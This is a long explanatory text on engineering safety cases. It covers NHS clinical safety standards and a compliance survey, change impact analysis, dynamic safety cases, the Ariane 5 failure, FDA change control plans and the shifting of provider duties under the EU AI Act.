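| Evidence | Software tests, trials with nurses | An inspection of the scales, training records, a monthly audit of recorded weights |

The company cannot make the software reject every unlikely weight, because some children really are that heavy. Staff must be able to override the warning, and in a hurry they will sometimes override it wrongly. The company therefore transfers two controls to the hospital, which must use scales that show only kilograms and weigh every child on admission. If the company rates the remaining risk as low, it is assuming that the hospital does both.

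The hospital copies the two controls into its log and looks for causes the company could not have known about, such as the three scales. It also needs evidence that the controls work. If an audit of 200 admissions finds that staff did not weigh 30 of the children, the control is failing, even though both safety cases are complete and signed.

Published cases show how many hazards a developer may leave to its customers. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written under DCB0129, lists 34 potential hazards and treats nine of them as implementation issues. It also has a section on hazards "transferred to implementation".

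Some developers also draft part of the hospital's case. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for a digital consent application, has a section for the controls that the hospital must put in place, which the hospital can fill in from the company's hazard log. This makes it hard to lose a control between the developer's log and the hospital's case. But the template also includes a sentence rating every hazard as acceptable or tolerable, so that "no further mitigation is required at this time". A hospital that keeps this sentence without making its own assessment is adopting the developer's opinion of wards the developer may never have seen.

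### The clinical safety officers

Both standards require the organisation to nominate a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer runs or oversees the hazard workshops, judges whether the evidence shows the risks are under control, and reviews the log and the safety case report. ISO 14971 calls for a suitable clinician on the risk team but does not require a named officer.

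The two officers need to know different things. In the dosing example, the company's officer has to judge whether a tired nurse would notice that 390 milligrams is too much, and therefore whether the warning is enough by itself. The hospital's officer has to know whether staff on the children's ward weigh patients at three in the morning, and must be willing to delay the launch if they do not.

This can be awkward, because both officers act for organisations that want the software in use. The company wants to sell it, and the hospital has often already paid for it. Four clinicians and digital health specialists who studied the system in 2025 say that an officer needs the confidence to challenge senior people at such moments, and that inexperienced officers find this harder. They say the usual training takes nine to twelve hours, much of it online.

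### How many systems have both cases

Nobody monitors compliance centrally. To measure it, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England (hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts and regional boards). By June 2025, 204 had replied, and 178 of those reported how many systems they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in one organisation, so a records system used by 50 trusts counts 50 times. This is the right unit for DCB0160, which requires a separate safety case from each of those trusts.

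| Safety cases that the organisation reported | Deployments | Deployments with usable answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Developer's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

Some organisations answered only some of the questions, so the third column varies and the shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent. The widely quoted figure of more than 10,000 deployments without assurance is extrapolated from the 5,982 that organisations reported, on the assumption that those that did not answer are much like those that did.

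The median organisation had both cases for 25.6 per cent of its systems. This is higher than the overall 17.3 per cent because the median gives every organisation equal weight, and those with many systems tended to have both cases for a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations had both cases for every system they used, and the largest of these had 50 systems. Sixteen had no case for any system.

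In the 746 deployments with only the developer's case, the list of transferred controls apparently reached the hospital, but the hospital has no safety case to show that it acted on them. In the 415 with only the hospital's case, the hospital could assess its prescribing system carefully and never learn that the developer was relying on the hospital to replace its scales. Most of the gap, however, consists of the 5,982 deployments with neither document, where there is no record that a handover began.

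### What a missing document shows

The study counted documents, not injuries, and did not compare patients in hospitals with and without safety cases, so it cannot show how much harm the missing cases do.

A developer could have written a thorough case for a product that is counted here as having neither case. One organisation told the researchers that it does not ask for DCB0129 documents when it buys software or record them, and that suppliers "should provide this by default".

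The count also depends on how each organisation interpreted the question. The request covered any hardware or software that provides information for health or social care, including clerical systems and medical devices. Later NHS guidance limits the standards to products used in direct care in real time or close to it. James Paget University Hospitals' *Freedom of Information Request* reports 352 systems, of which 18 had both cases, 29 had only the developer's and one had only the hospital's. That leaves 304 with neither, some of which may be office systems that the later guidance would exempt.

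Other organisations counted too narrowly. One included only its "five core" patient record systems, and three hospital or other provider trusts claimed to use just three systems each. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that the real gap is probably wider than they measured. They may be right, but the broad definition tends to make the measured gap too wide, and their data cannot show which error is larger.

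The researchers also did not read the safety cases. They say they know of cases that were barely altered templates, cases that hospitals had borrowed whole from other organisations, and cases that nobody updated after the software changed. A survey like this one would have counted the Nimrod's safety case as present, even though it left a fire hazard unexamined.

Two of the four researchers, Oskrochi and Grimes, declare that they sell clinical safety services, so they would gain if hospitals took the standards more seriously. That is a reason to be careful with the paper's more alarming language, but not to doubt the hospitals' figures.

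In 2024 a council of NHS clinical safety officers argued that the risk from systems that have run for many years without trouble "is likely lower". Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, citing faults that went unnoticed for years. From 2009 to 2016, an error in how one company's software for family doctors fed patients' records into QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, affected at least 260,000 people. Incompatible systems in the national breast screening programme affected 122,000 women over nine years.

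These examples refute the idea that software must be safe if nobody complains about it. Users would complain about a system that crashed every morning, so years without complaints are decent evidence against that kind of fault, but they are poor evidence against a plausible wrong number, because nobody complains about an error they cannot see. However, the researchers chose the examples because the software had failed, and the examples do not show that a safety case would have found the fault sooner.

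### Why hospitals do not write them

In August 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up in BMJ Innovations, using comments that organisations had added to their replies and previously unpublished staffing figures. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, organisations had on average the equivalent of one full-time clinical safety officer. NHS trusts averaged 1.3 and the regional boards 0.4.

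The situation is probably even worse than these numbers suggest. Officers typically do the job alongside other duties, and 22 organisations could not say how much time theirs spent on it. Eleven had made it part of a senior post such as chief nurse, and the researchers point out that people in these posts have the least time for it.

James Paget has one full-time officer and lacks its own safety case for 333 of its 352 systems. If each case took a week, that officer would need more than six years to write them all, with no time for new software or updates to existing software. Even if half of the systems were out of scope, the backlog would take more than three years.

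The researchers identify four causes of low compliance: organisations misunderstand the standards, their governance is immature, their procedures for checking software do not work, and they treat the safety officer's job as an extra duty. The researchers think each cause makes the others worse. Their evidence is a set of written comments, and they could not ask the people who wrote them to explain, so they could find causes but not tell which matters most.

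Some of the comments describe a decision rather than a misunderstanding. One organisation started its clinical safety process in 2022 and chose to apply it only to new systems and upgrades. Another looks at an old system only when somebody develops it further or a serious incident occurs. Better training would not change either policy, but more staff might.

BMJ Group gives 211 replies and 14,848 technologies, slightly more than the 204 and 14,747 in the 2025 paper, and does not explain the difference. Late replies are a plausible reason, because the paper's count stopped in June 2025. The main percentages are the same, at about 70 per cent with no assurance and 17 per cent with both cases.

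### "Mandatory" and "have regard"

The law on both standards is less strict than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest. They describe the standards as legal requirements and say that an NHS organisation must not buy or deploy software without them. The standards rest on section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally required health bodies to "have regard to" them. According to NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards*, this meant that public bodies did not have to comply if they had a justification. The law firm Mills & Reeve adds that the 2012 Act attached no consequences to non-compliance.

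Parliament has since strengthened the section, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. In July 2025 "have regard to" became "must comply", and from February 2026 the duty can extend to IT suppliers. The amended part of the Act, *Health and adult social care services*, defines suppliers broadly enough to include a company that gives its software away, and allows regulations that let the publisher of a standard waive the duty.

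NHS England's position is that the amended section does not yet bind hospitals and developers to the two standards, although its wording alone could suggest otherwise. Health and care bodies are still required only to have regard to the 2018 versions, but future versions are "likely to leverage these enhanced powers".

NHS England has not been consistent about this. *Clinical risk management standards* states that compliance with both standards is "mandatory" under the 2012 Act. It also says that NHS bodies must comply with mandatory information standards as a condition of their provider licence, which may give the current versions more force than the statute alone does.

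The 5,982 deployments in the survey with neither case cannot all be counted as breaches of the law. A hospital that considers DCB0160, decides to leave an old rota system until its next upgrade and writes down why has probably had regard to the standard, even though it has no safety case. A hospital that has never heard of DCB0160 has not had regard to it, but both hospitals would report a missing document.

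Pressure on developers to write safety cases has come mainly from customers, because a hospital can refuse to buy software without one. Shahidipour says that NHS buyers routinely check for a safety case. The survey suggests that many do not, or do not keep what they receive, since about three-quarters of deployments had no developer's case on record.

### The 2026 review

NHS England is now revising both standards. It began by holding 11 focus groups with developers, care providers, safety officers and other specialists between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the requirements to be mandatory, and they consistently said that the current ways of securing compliance were too weak. However, people who agree to join a discussion of DCB0160 are likely to favour it, and the groups may have heard little from hospitals that ignore it.

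NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It has promised a report on the responses and a proposed approach to the revision, but appears to have published neither by early October.

NHS England asked several questions whose answers could change who does what. It asked whether to keep the clinical safety officer, and whether experienced people without a clinical registration could do the job. It also asked whether low-risk products should meet fewer requirements, which would help a trust with hundreds of systems and one officer. Another question was about organisations' accountability for risks that transfer across systems. The answer could settle whether a developer should check that a hospital has put in place the controls the developer transferred to it. At present, the developer has to disclose those controls and the hospital has to act on them.

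For old software, one option is to accept a retrospective argument that the system is "proven in-use". This would clear much of the backlog with little work, but it would treat years without a known accident as a substitute for looking for hazards, as the Nimrod's engineers did. A safer version would require the hospital to show that its staff would have noticed the fault in question. A hospital could show this for a system that loses appointments, but not for one that occasionally displays the wrong dose.

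Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of developers' safety cases, preferably public, and an outside body to hold organisations to account. The database would be a clear improvement, because each hospital now has to request the same document separately and many fail to. It would not supply the hospital's own safety case, which depends on local scales, staff and records. In the follow-up, the researchers propose that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, should enforce the standards.

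Enforcement without more safety officers could make the hospitals' cases worse. A trust with one officer, 333 missing cases and an upcoming inspection would be tempted to fill in the developers' templates, and an inspector who only counted documents would pass the trust.

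## Maintenance and in-service change, and how to find which claims no longer hold

A hospital has to maintain even a careful safety case for its prescribing system, because a software update or a new ward routine can make part of the case false. Rewriting the whole case after every change would take too long, and ignoring a change could be dangerous, so somebody has to work out which claims and evidence the change affects. Engineers call this change impact analysis.

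In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid propose a method that uses the argument diagram to maintain a safety case. Drawing partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, they found that engineers struggled to tell which changes mattered and to follow the indirect effects through long documents. They also note that most safety cases would need updating even if nothing changed, because developers write them before the system enters service, using predictions that experience may contradict.

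### Tracing a change through the argument

Suppose the factory fits its press with a cheaper brake pad. The part of the safety case about stopping the plates has six elements.

| Element | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The plates stop before a hand can reach them | Still true, with 60 milliseconds to spare instead of 100 |
| Context | A hand takes at least 300 milliseconds to get from the buttons to the plates | Unaffected |
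| Control goal | The control system cuts the power within 50 milliseconds | Unaffected |
| Control evidence | Timing tests of the control system | Unaffected |
| Brake goal | The brake then stops the plates within 150 milliseconds | False, so restated as 190 milliseconds |
| Brake evidence | Stopping tests with the old pad, worn to its limit | No longer valid, so replaced by tests with the new pad |

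The method has five steps. The first, which can be the hardest, is to recognise that something has challenged the safety case. The clerk who orders the new pad may notice only that it costs less. A change in behaviour is even harder to spot. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument depends on drivers responding to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often they may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the argument then fails even though the buzzer still works.

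Next, the engineer expresses the challenge in terms of the argument and marks with a cross the requirements, evidence or context it affects. Here that is the brake evidence, because the tests used the old pad.

The third step is to follow the lines of the diagram from that element to everything the challenge might affect. The brake evidence supports the brake goal, which supports the top goal, so both are in doubt. The tracing rules are deliberately pessimistic, so the engineer must decide which possible effects are real. New tests show that the brake takes 190 milliseconds, so the brake goal is false. The total stopping time rises from 200 to 240 milliseconds, but a hand still needs 300, so the top goal remains true and the effect stops there. The engineer also notes why the pad does not affect how quickly the control system cuts the power. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording such "no-impact"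 decisions so that others can check them later.

The last two steps are to choose a repair and carry it out, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down. In this example, the engineer restates the brake goal and replaces the old test results.

If a worse pad took 260 milliseconds at its wear limit, the total would be 310 milliseconds, the top goal would be false, and updating the safety case would not be enough. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the requirement could be weakened, the context narrowed, or more evidence found that would help. Nobody could sensibly weaken a requirement that the plates stop before a hand reaches them, but the factory could replace the pads before they wear that far, go back to the old ones, or move the buttons further away. The engineer then has to trace the effects of the repair too. For example, moving the buttons would slow the worker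 down, which would give the foreman another reason to tape one of them down.

### What stops an effect from spreading

The 100-millisecond margin was large enough to accommodate the change of brake pad. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone and advise developers to build margins into their arguments. They also recommend supporting important claims with independent kinds of evidence.

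Kelly and McDermid's main example is a computer system that must respond within 5 seconds to shut down a nuclear reactor. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the tool that analysed the code. The tests still support the 5-second claim, so the claims that depend on it are unaffected and the engineers could postpone the repair. Kelly and McDermid think it is probably best to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. This is good advice, because the tests give only the slowest response observed, while the analysis is meant to find the slowest one possible.

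A change of context usually puts more of the argument in doubt than a change of evidence, because a goal's context also applies to every goal below it. If the factory moved the buttons, the engineer would have to check the top goal and all four elements that support it.

The method can follow only the dependencies that the diagram records. For example, the diagram may not show that a fault tree takes its numbers from an analysis of how components fail. On the Nimrod, the method would have helped if somebody had recorded that the hot ducts were safe because no fuel could reach them. The refuelling system fitted in about 1989 would have challenged that assumption.

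Kelly and McDermid say that using the method on anything beyond a trivial example requires software, although the software can only list possible effects for an engineer to judge. They do not report testing whether engineers who use the method miss fewer effects than those who don't.

### Events that should prompt a review

Engineers can trace a change only if someone reports it, so the Military Aviation Authority lists twelve events in RA 1205 that should lead to a review of an aircraft's safety case, in addition to the yearly review. These events fall into four groups.

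| What changes | Events that should prompt a review |
|---|---|
| The system | A design change in service; a significant concern about continuing airworthiness |
| Its use | A change in the operating context; a major change to the statement of how the operator intends to use the aircraft; a change to the document that permits it to fly; recognition of a new higher-risk activity; any proposed change to its retirement date |
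| Its owner | Permanent transfer to another operating authority, or a new duty holder; a change that requires a new registration certificate |
| Outside knowledge, or the argument itself | An accident, a major incident or a return to flying; the wider industry's adoption of a new safety technology or technique as good practice; a material change to the safety argument |

Only a design change always alters the aircraft. The events under use and ownership can all happen without anyone modifying it. A concern about airworthiness might come from a new crack or from a flaw present since manufacture. An accident to one aircraft can cast doubt on the safety argument for the whole fleet.

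The trigger about good practice follows from the ALARP test. If other operators start fitting a device that protects aircraft from striking power cables, an aircraft without one is as safe as before, but its duty holder can no longer claim to follow good practice and must fit the device or justify leaving it out. A later retirement date also matters, because the evidence about wear and fatigue may cover only the planned life. The Nimrod was flying past its planned retirement when XV230 was lost.

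The owner of the case decides whether an event calls for a review, after consulting others such as the engineers responsible for the aircraft type. Most of these events leave a record, such as an accident report or a signed transfer, but a gradual change in use may not. For example, if crews fly slightly lower every year, the owner needs data from operation to notice that the operating context has changed.

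### Thresholds on failure rates

Developers often take the failure rate of a component from a handbook, and the rate may be wrong for the place where people use it. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, compare these rates with what happens in service. Their "safety contract" records the assumed failure rate of one component and the highest rate at which the system would still meet its safety target. (The safety case contracts described earlier do a different job, joining modules of an argument.)

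Monitoring every component would be impractical, so engineers rank the components in the fault tree by how much the risk would rise if each one were certain to fail. They can then adjust the list, for example by dropping a component whose failure rate is well established. For each remaining component, they calculate the maximum acceptable failure rate while holding the others constant. The contract also refers to the fault tree and to the part of the safety argument that relies on it. If the observed rate exceeds the maximum, engineers can use these references to start tracing the effects.

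For example, the design case for the storage tank's protective device assumes one hidden failure per million hours. With annual tests, the device would still meet safety integrity level 2 at any rate below about 2.3 per million hours. Suppose a company has 50 of these devices and finds six hidden faults in five years, when it expected about two. The observed rate is about 2.7 per million hours, which is above that limit and breaks the contract.

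This would be of little use in a plant with only one device, because at the assumed rate the device would fail once every 114 years on average. The problem is worse for very reliable components. Jaradat and Punnekkat apply their method to automated guided vehicles, and one of their contracts allows a vehicle's control system at most 3.41 × 10⁻¹² dangerous failures an hour. At that rate, a thousand vehicles running continuously would have one failure in about 33,000 years. A single failure would therefore be a strong warning that the assumed rate was wrong, but a decade without one would barely support it.

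Jaradat's doctoral thesis, *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2018), describes the approach more generally as setting thresholds for selected safety requirements and comparing them with operating data. He calls the approach promising but says the finding is preliminary.

### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed the "dynamic safety case", in which monitoring leads to changes in the argument itself. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes its lifecycle as having four stages. In the first, engineers identify the sources of uncertainty in the argument, and in the third, they use operating data to update their confidence in the claims concerned.

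A safety argument can be valid when a system enters service and still need updating later. The factory's original brake tests, for example, were good evidence until somebody changed the pad. The traditional view, which *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts with its own, is therefore too strict. It holds that an argument should seldom need updating, and that one that needs it after the system enters service must have been invalid from the start.

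*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses illustrative numbers to show how risk can rise while nothing visibly goes wrong. In the example, an aircraft taxis automatically, with a neural network estimating its position relative to the runway's centreline. If the network goes wrong, a backup should disengage it. The backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75 per cent. To free the runway sooner, the operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the backup acts. In ten taxi runs after this change, the backup fails four times by the original standard.

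Denney and Pai add these runs to the test results, which lowers the estimated success rate to 30 in 42, or 71 per cent. They also raise their estimate of how often the network will need the backup. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but stays in the same risk category. Next the operator allows the aircraft to stray further from the centreline and delays the emergency braking. The estimated chance reaches 24 in 100,000, 15 times the original and above the approved level. Even then, the operator would have nearly a four in five chance of completing 1,000 taxi runs without an accident, so it could easily conclude that the changes were safe.

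The calculation is weak because the 32 tests were done before the operator changed the backup, and they outweigh the ten runs since. Those ten runs alone give a success rate of 60 per cent. Denney and Pai also set a threshold of two failures in ten runs, which the operator exceeded at once. But a backup that still worked 75 per cent of the time would exceed that threshold by chance in almost half of all sets of ten runs. Ten runs are too few for either method to show whether the backup has become less reliable. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation, but their software so far uses only the averages.

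Their framework also provides much of what Fenn and colleagues find missing from bow-ties, because it attaches a reliability estimate to each barrier and links the barriers to the safety argument.

Practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people.

### What monitoring misses

If the press recorded how long the plates take to stop on every cycle, the record would show a slowly worsening brake before anyone was hurt. It would not show that the foreman had taped down a button, because the brake would work as well as ever. The factory could program the press to report a button that stays down for an hour, but only if somebody had foreseen that a button might be taped down.

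UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to attach thresholds to claims. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a breached threshold means the claim is false, but that the claim can also be false without a breach. A large safety case also contains more claims than anyone could monitor. Even a correct warning may come too late, because engineers need time to find the cause and restrict or repair the system.

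They suggest monitoring the thresholds themselves. If a vehicle crashes while every early-warning measurement is within its limits, the developer was measuring the wrong things. It would be better to learn this from near misses.

Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy start from the safety argument instead. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, they look for ways each claim could fail during operation and use these to decide what to monitor. This should lead to better measurements than using whatever data the machine already records, but it cannot reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

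### When any change restarts approval

Finding a false claim is of little use if correcting it is too expensive. *Misuse of safety cases*, by Ello Weits of the engineering firm Movares and Stefano Stanghellini of the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, says this is a problem in railway signalling. An independent assessor examines the safety case for a baseline, meaning a fixed version of the equipment, software and documents, and a regulator may then have to approve it. The paper says that any later change makes the case invalid unless the company repeats the assessment and approval or shows that the change is insignificant. In practice it is hard to tell which changes are significant, so the "safe" reaction is to leave the baseline alone.

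One example is a minor error in calculating the distance at which a train counts as approaching. To control the risk, the railway told signallers to cancel a route by hand only if they knew that no train was approaching or that any approaching train had stopped. Engineers could have corrected the error, but the restriction lasted a long time because the burden of approval led the people responsible to decide against updating the approved design.

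Companies may also delay security patches, because these can end up on the same list as changes to the signalling itself. Other fixes accumulate in a log, and staff rediscover the same faults and record them again. The state of the system becomes harder to determine, which makes the next update harder.

Weits and Stanghellini admit that they simplified and perhaps distorted their examples, and they call their paper "to some extent" a work of fiction. So it is poor evidence of how often railways put off useful changes. Alstom would also benefit from cheaper approvals. But the incentive Weits and Stanghellini describe is real wherever a small correction costs nearly as much to approve as a large one.

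Weits and Stanghellini's main remedy is for companies to update the hazard log, test results and record of the current configuration continuously. The safety case would then be a short extract from these records that a company could produce at any moment. They cite the railway engineer Wim Coenraad, who argued in 2009 that a company with good processes should need only ten pages and two weeks to write a safety case. Insignificant changes could go ahead quickly, and assessors would concentrate on how the company manages safety. Weits and Stanghellini expect some difficulty in opening suppliers' processes to customers, because suppliers want to keep some of them confidential.

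Continuous records would help with any safety case. But a ten-page case is risky if the assessor does not read the detailed reports, as happened with the Nimrod's independent adviser. The assessor would need to check the short case against samples of the full records.

Weits and Stanghellini also suggest handling security updates separately so that companies can install them faster. This is reasonable if the company can show that a patch cannot affect a safety function. A patch that slowed down the computer controlling the signals would be a safety change, even if it were classified as a security update.

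Unless a regulator has approved a type of change in advance, somebody still has to decide whether a change is significant. Kelly and McDermid's method could help, because an assessor could check the recorded reason why each effect is supposed to stop where it does. But companies must not judge every change against the original approval, because changes that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. The original press stops in 200 milliseconds, and a hand takes 300 to reach the plates. Fitting the cheaper pad would raise the stopping time to 240, which is acceptable. Moving the buttons closer, so that a hand took only 230, would also be acceptable with the old pad. A factory that compared each change with the original press could approve both, and the plates would still be moving when the worker's hand reached them.

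## Updates and new uses, and who must argue the case again

A nuclear licensee has to revise its station's safety case after any change, no matter who made the change. Most software has no single owner with that responsibility, so the duty depends on who changed what. Suppose a hospital uses software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. The developer tested it on adults and wrote a safety case for that use. Three parties could now undermine that safety case.

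| Change | Claims that fail first | Who knows enough to repair them | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the software, and the hospital uses it as before | That the installed version performs like the tested one | The developer, except for effects on the hospital's own procedures | The developer, though the hospital must recheck its own case |
| The hospital starts using the same software on children | That the tests covered the patients | The hospital knows the patients, and the developer knows the software's limits | The law varies, and is sometimes unclear |
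| A contractor alters the software to suit a new scanner | Any claim that depends on the altered part | The contractor knows the alteration, and the developer knows the rest | In the European Union, usually the contractor |

A new use is the easiest of these changes to miss, because nobody issues a new version. If a hospital starts scanning children, every test result remains true, but the results cover only adults. The developer may not know about the new use, and the hospital may not know that the developer used no children's scans.

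### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 because its builders put old software to a new use. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to two units, one a backup for the other, that measured the rocket's position and movement. They were practically the same as the units on Ariane 4, particularly in their software.

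Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it so that the rockets would have the same software.

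While it ran, the alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in operations like this one, but they protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, either were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

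This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the bias rose in proportion, even a threefold margin on Ariane 4 would have disappeared.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number overflowed in the backup unit, which shut down. The active unit, running the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The specification required a shutdown after any such error because it was written for random hardware faults, which a spare unit can cover. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, began to break up under the aerodynamic load and destroyed itself, as designed.

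The supplier of the units had followed its specification. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification, so nobody tested the units against the trajectory. The project ran many simulations of complete flights, but used software models instead of the real units, partly because the units were supposed to have been fully qualified already. Lions accepts that the reasons for using models were technically valid, but thinks it was risky to rely on separate tests of the units or their record on Ariane 4.

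Change impact analysis would have found the danger only if somebody had recorded the assumption about velocity where reviewers could see it. The inquiry found nothing in the source code to justify leaving the variables unprotected, and the volume of other documents effectively hid the assumption from outside reviewers. Lions therefore recommends that engineers identify the software's implicit assumptions, state every restriction on a unit's use, and include the trajectory in specifications and tests. He also recommends giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself.

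These are good rules for anyone reusing software, but they require the original developer and the new user to exchange information. Neither the software's velocity limit nor the rocket's trajectory was enough on its own, but the supplier could have stated the largest velocity its software could handle, and the rocket's designers could have compared that with their trajectory.

### Justifying later changes in advance

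When the developer makes the change, it can sometimes argue part of the case beforehand. In the United States, manufacturers usually need to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they significantly change a medical device. This is a heavy burden for software that improves each time its developer retrains it, so the FDA lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the changes in such a plan as "pre-authorized".

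The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. For the stroke software, they might be:

- **The planned modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the software every six months on new scans of adults from the same types of scanner.
- **The method for developing, validating and introducing them.** The manufacturer will test each version on scans that it never uses for training, including 200 from patients with strokes. It will release a version only if it finds at least 180 of the strokes and raises few enough false alarms.
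- **An assessment of their impact.** New scans might come mainly from one hospital and make the software worse elsewhere, so the manufacturer will also check the results for each hospital.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then release each version that follows the plan without another submission. A version that extended the software to children would not qualify, because the plan does not describe that change. Nor would a retrained version that found only 170 strokes, because it would fail the agreed test. A hospital could not use the plan to justify its own decision to scan children, since the plan covers modifications by the manufacturer.

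Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission and which labelling and quality system duties apply. The guidance is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's usual statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

The FDA asks for reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, rather than a safety case, and a plan extends that assurance to versions that do not exist yet. The assurance for those versions can therefore be no stronger than the plan's tests. If a new version of the stroke software really found only 88 per cent of strokes, it would still have more than a one in five chance of finding at least 180 of the 200 in the test. A manufacturer that tried several versions on the same scans and released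 the best one would be even more likely to let a poor version through.

### An improvement that makes a ward less safe

A hospital may have to revise its own safety case even if the developer's update works perfectly. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital that connects AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm limits, which are tighter for high-risk patients.

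The vendor of the first system then retrains it on more recent patients, as planned, and the system's estimates for elderly people become more accurate. Suppose it now rates 120 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk instead of 200. At least 80 of them then get looser alarm limits, although nobody has changed the monitoring system, because that system's vendor chose the limits to suit the old ratings. Some of these patients may now deteriorate further before a nurse hears an alarm.

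Neither vendor has made a mistake that its own tests would reveal. Schnurr uses the example to ask how the law should divide responsibility when the risk comes from the connection between systems, but does not answer the question. The hospital is best placed to find the problem because it connected the systems, but it can do so only if the first vendor announces the update and explains how the ratings will shift.

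### When a user becomes the "provider"

The European Union's AI Act sometimes moves the developer's duties to whoever changed the system or its purpose. Under the Act, the "provider" is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain purposes in fields such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some regulated products.

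The Act does not require a safety case by name. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and then carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets them. According to *Article 43* on the European Commission's website, providers do this assessment themselves, without an outside body, for most of the listed purposes, including recruitment. A deployer that becomes a provider may therefore have to assess its own work on a system that somebody else designed.

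Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

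The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The "intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use that the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so it has much the same role as the operating context in a safety case.

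A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will use it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require one. If a system continues to learn in use, the resulting changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plan, but no regulator would review the plan beforehand if the provider assesses itself.

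Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff start using it to judge existing employees for promotion. They give it performance reviews and attendance records, which the developer never used to train or test it, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then be the provider.

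Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, or change the scoring weights through settings that the vendor supplied. The vendor might replace the AI model with a newer one. How to classify each change depends largely on what the original assessment covered. A vendor that assesses a wide range of settings does more work at first but saves its customers from reassessing the system later. Customers should therefore ask which settings were assessed before they buy.

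Under EU product guidance, which Schnurr thinks could inform the AI rules, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. The company still has to identify those aspects, which is the purpose of change impact analysis.

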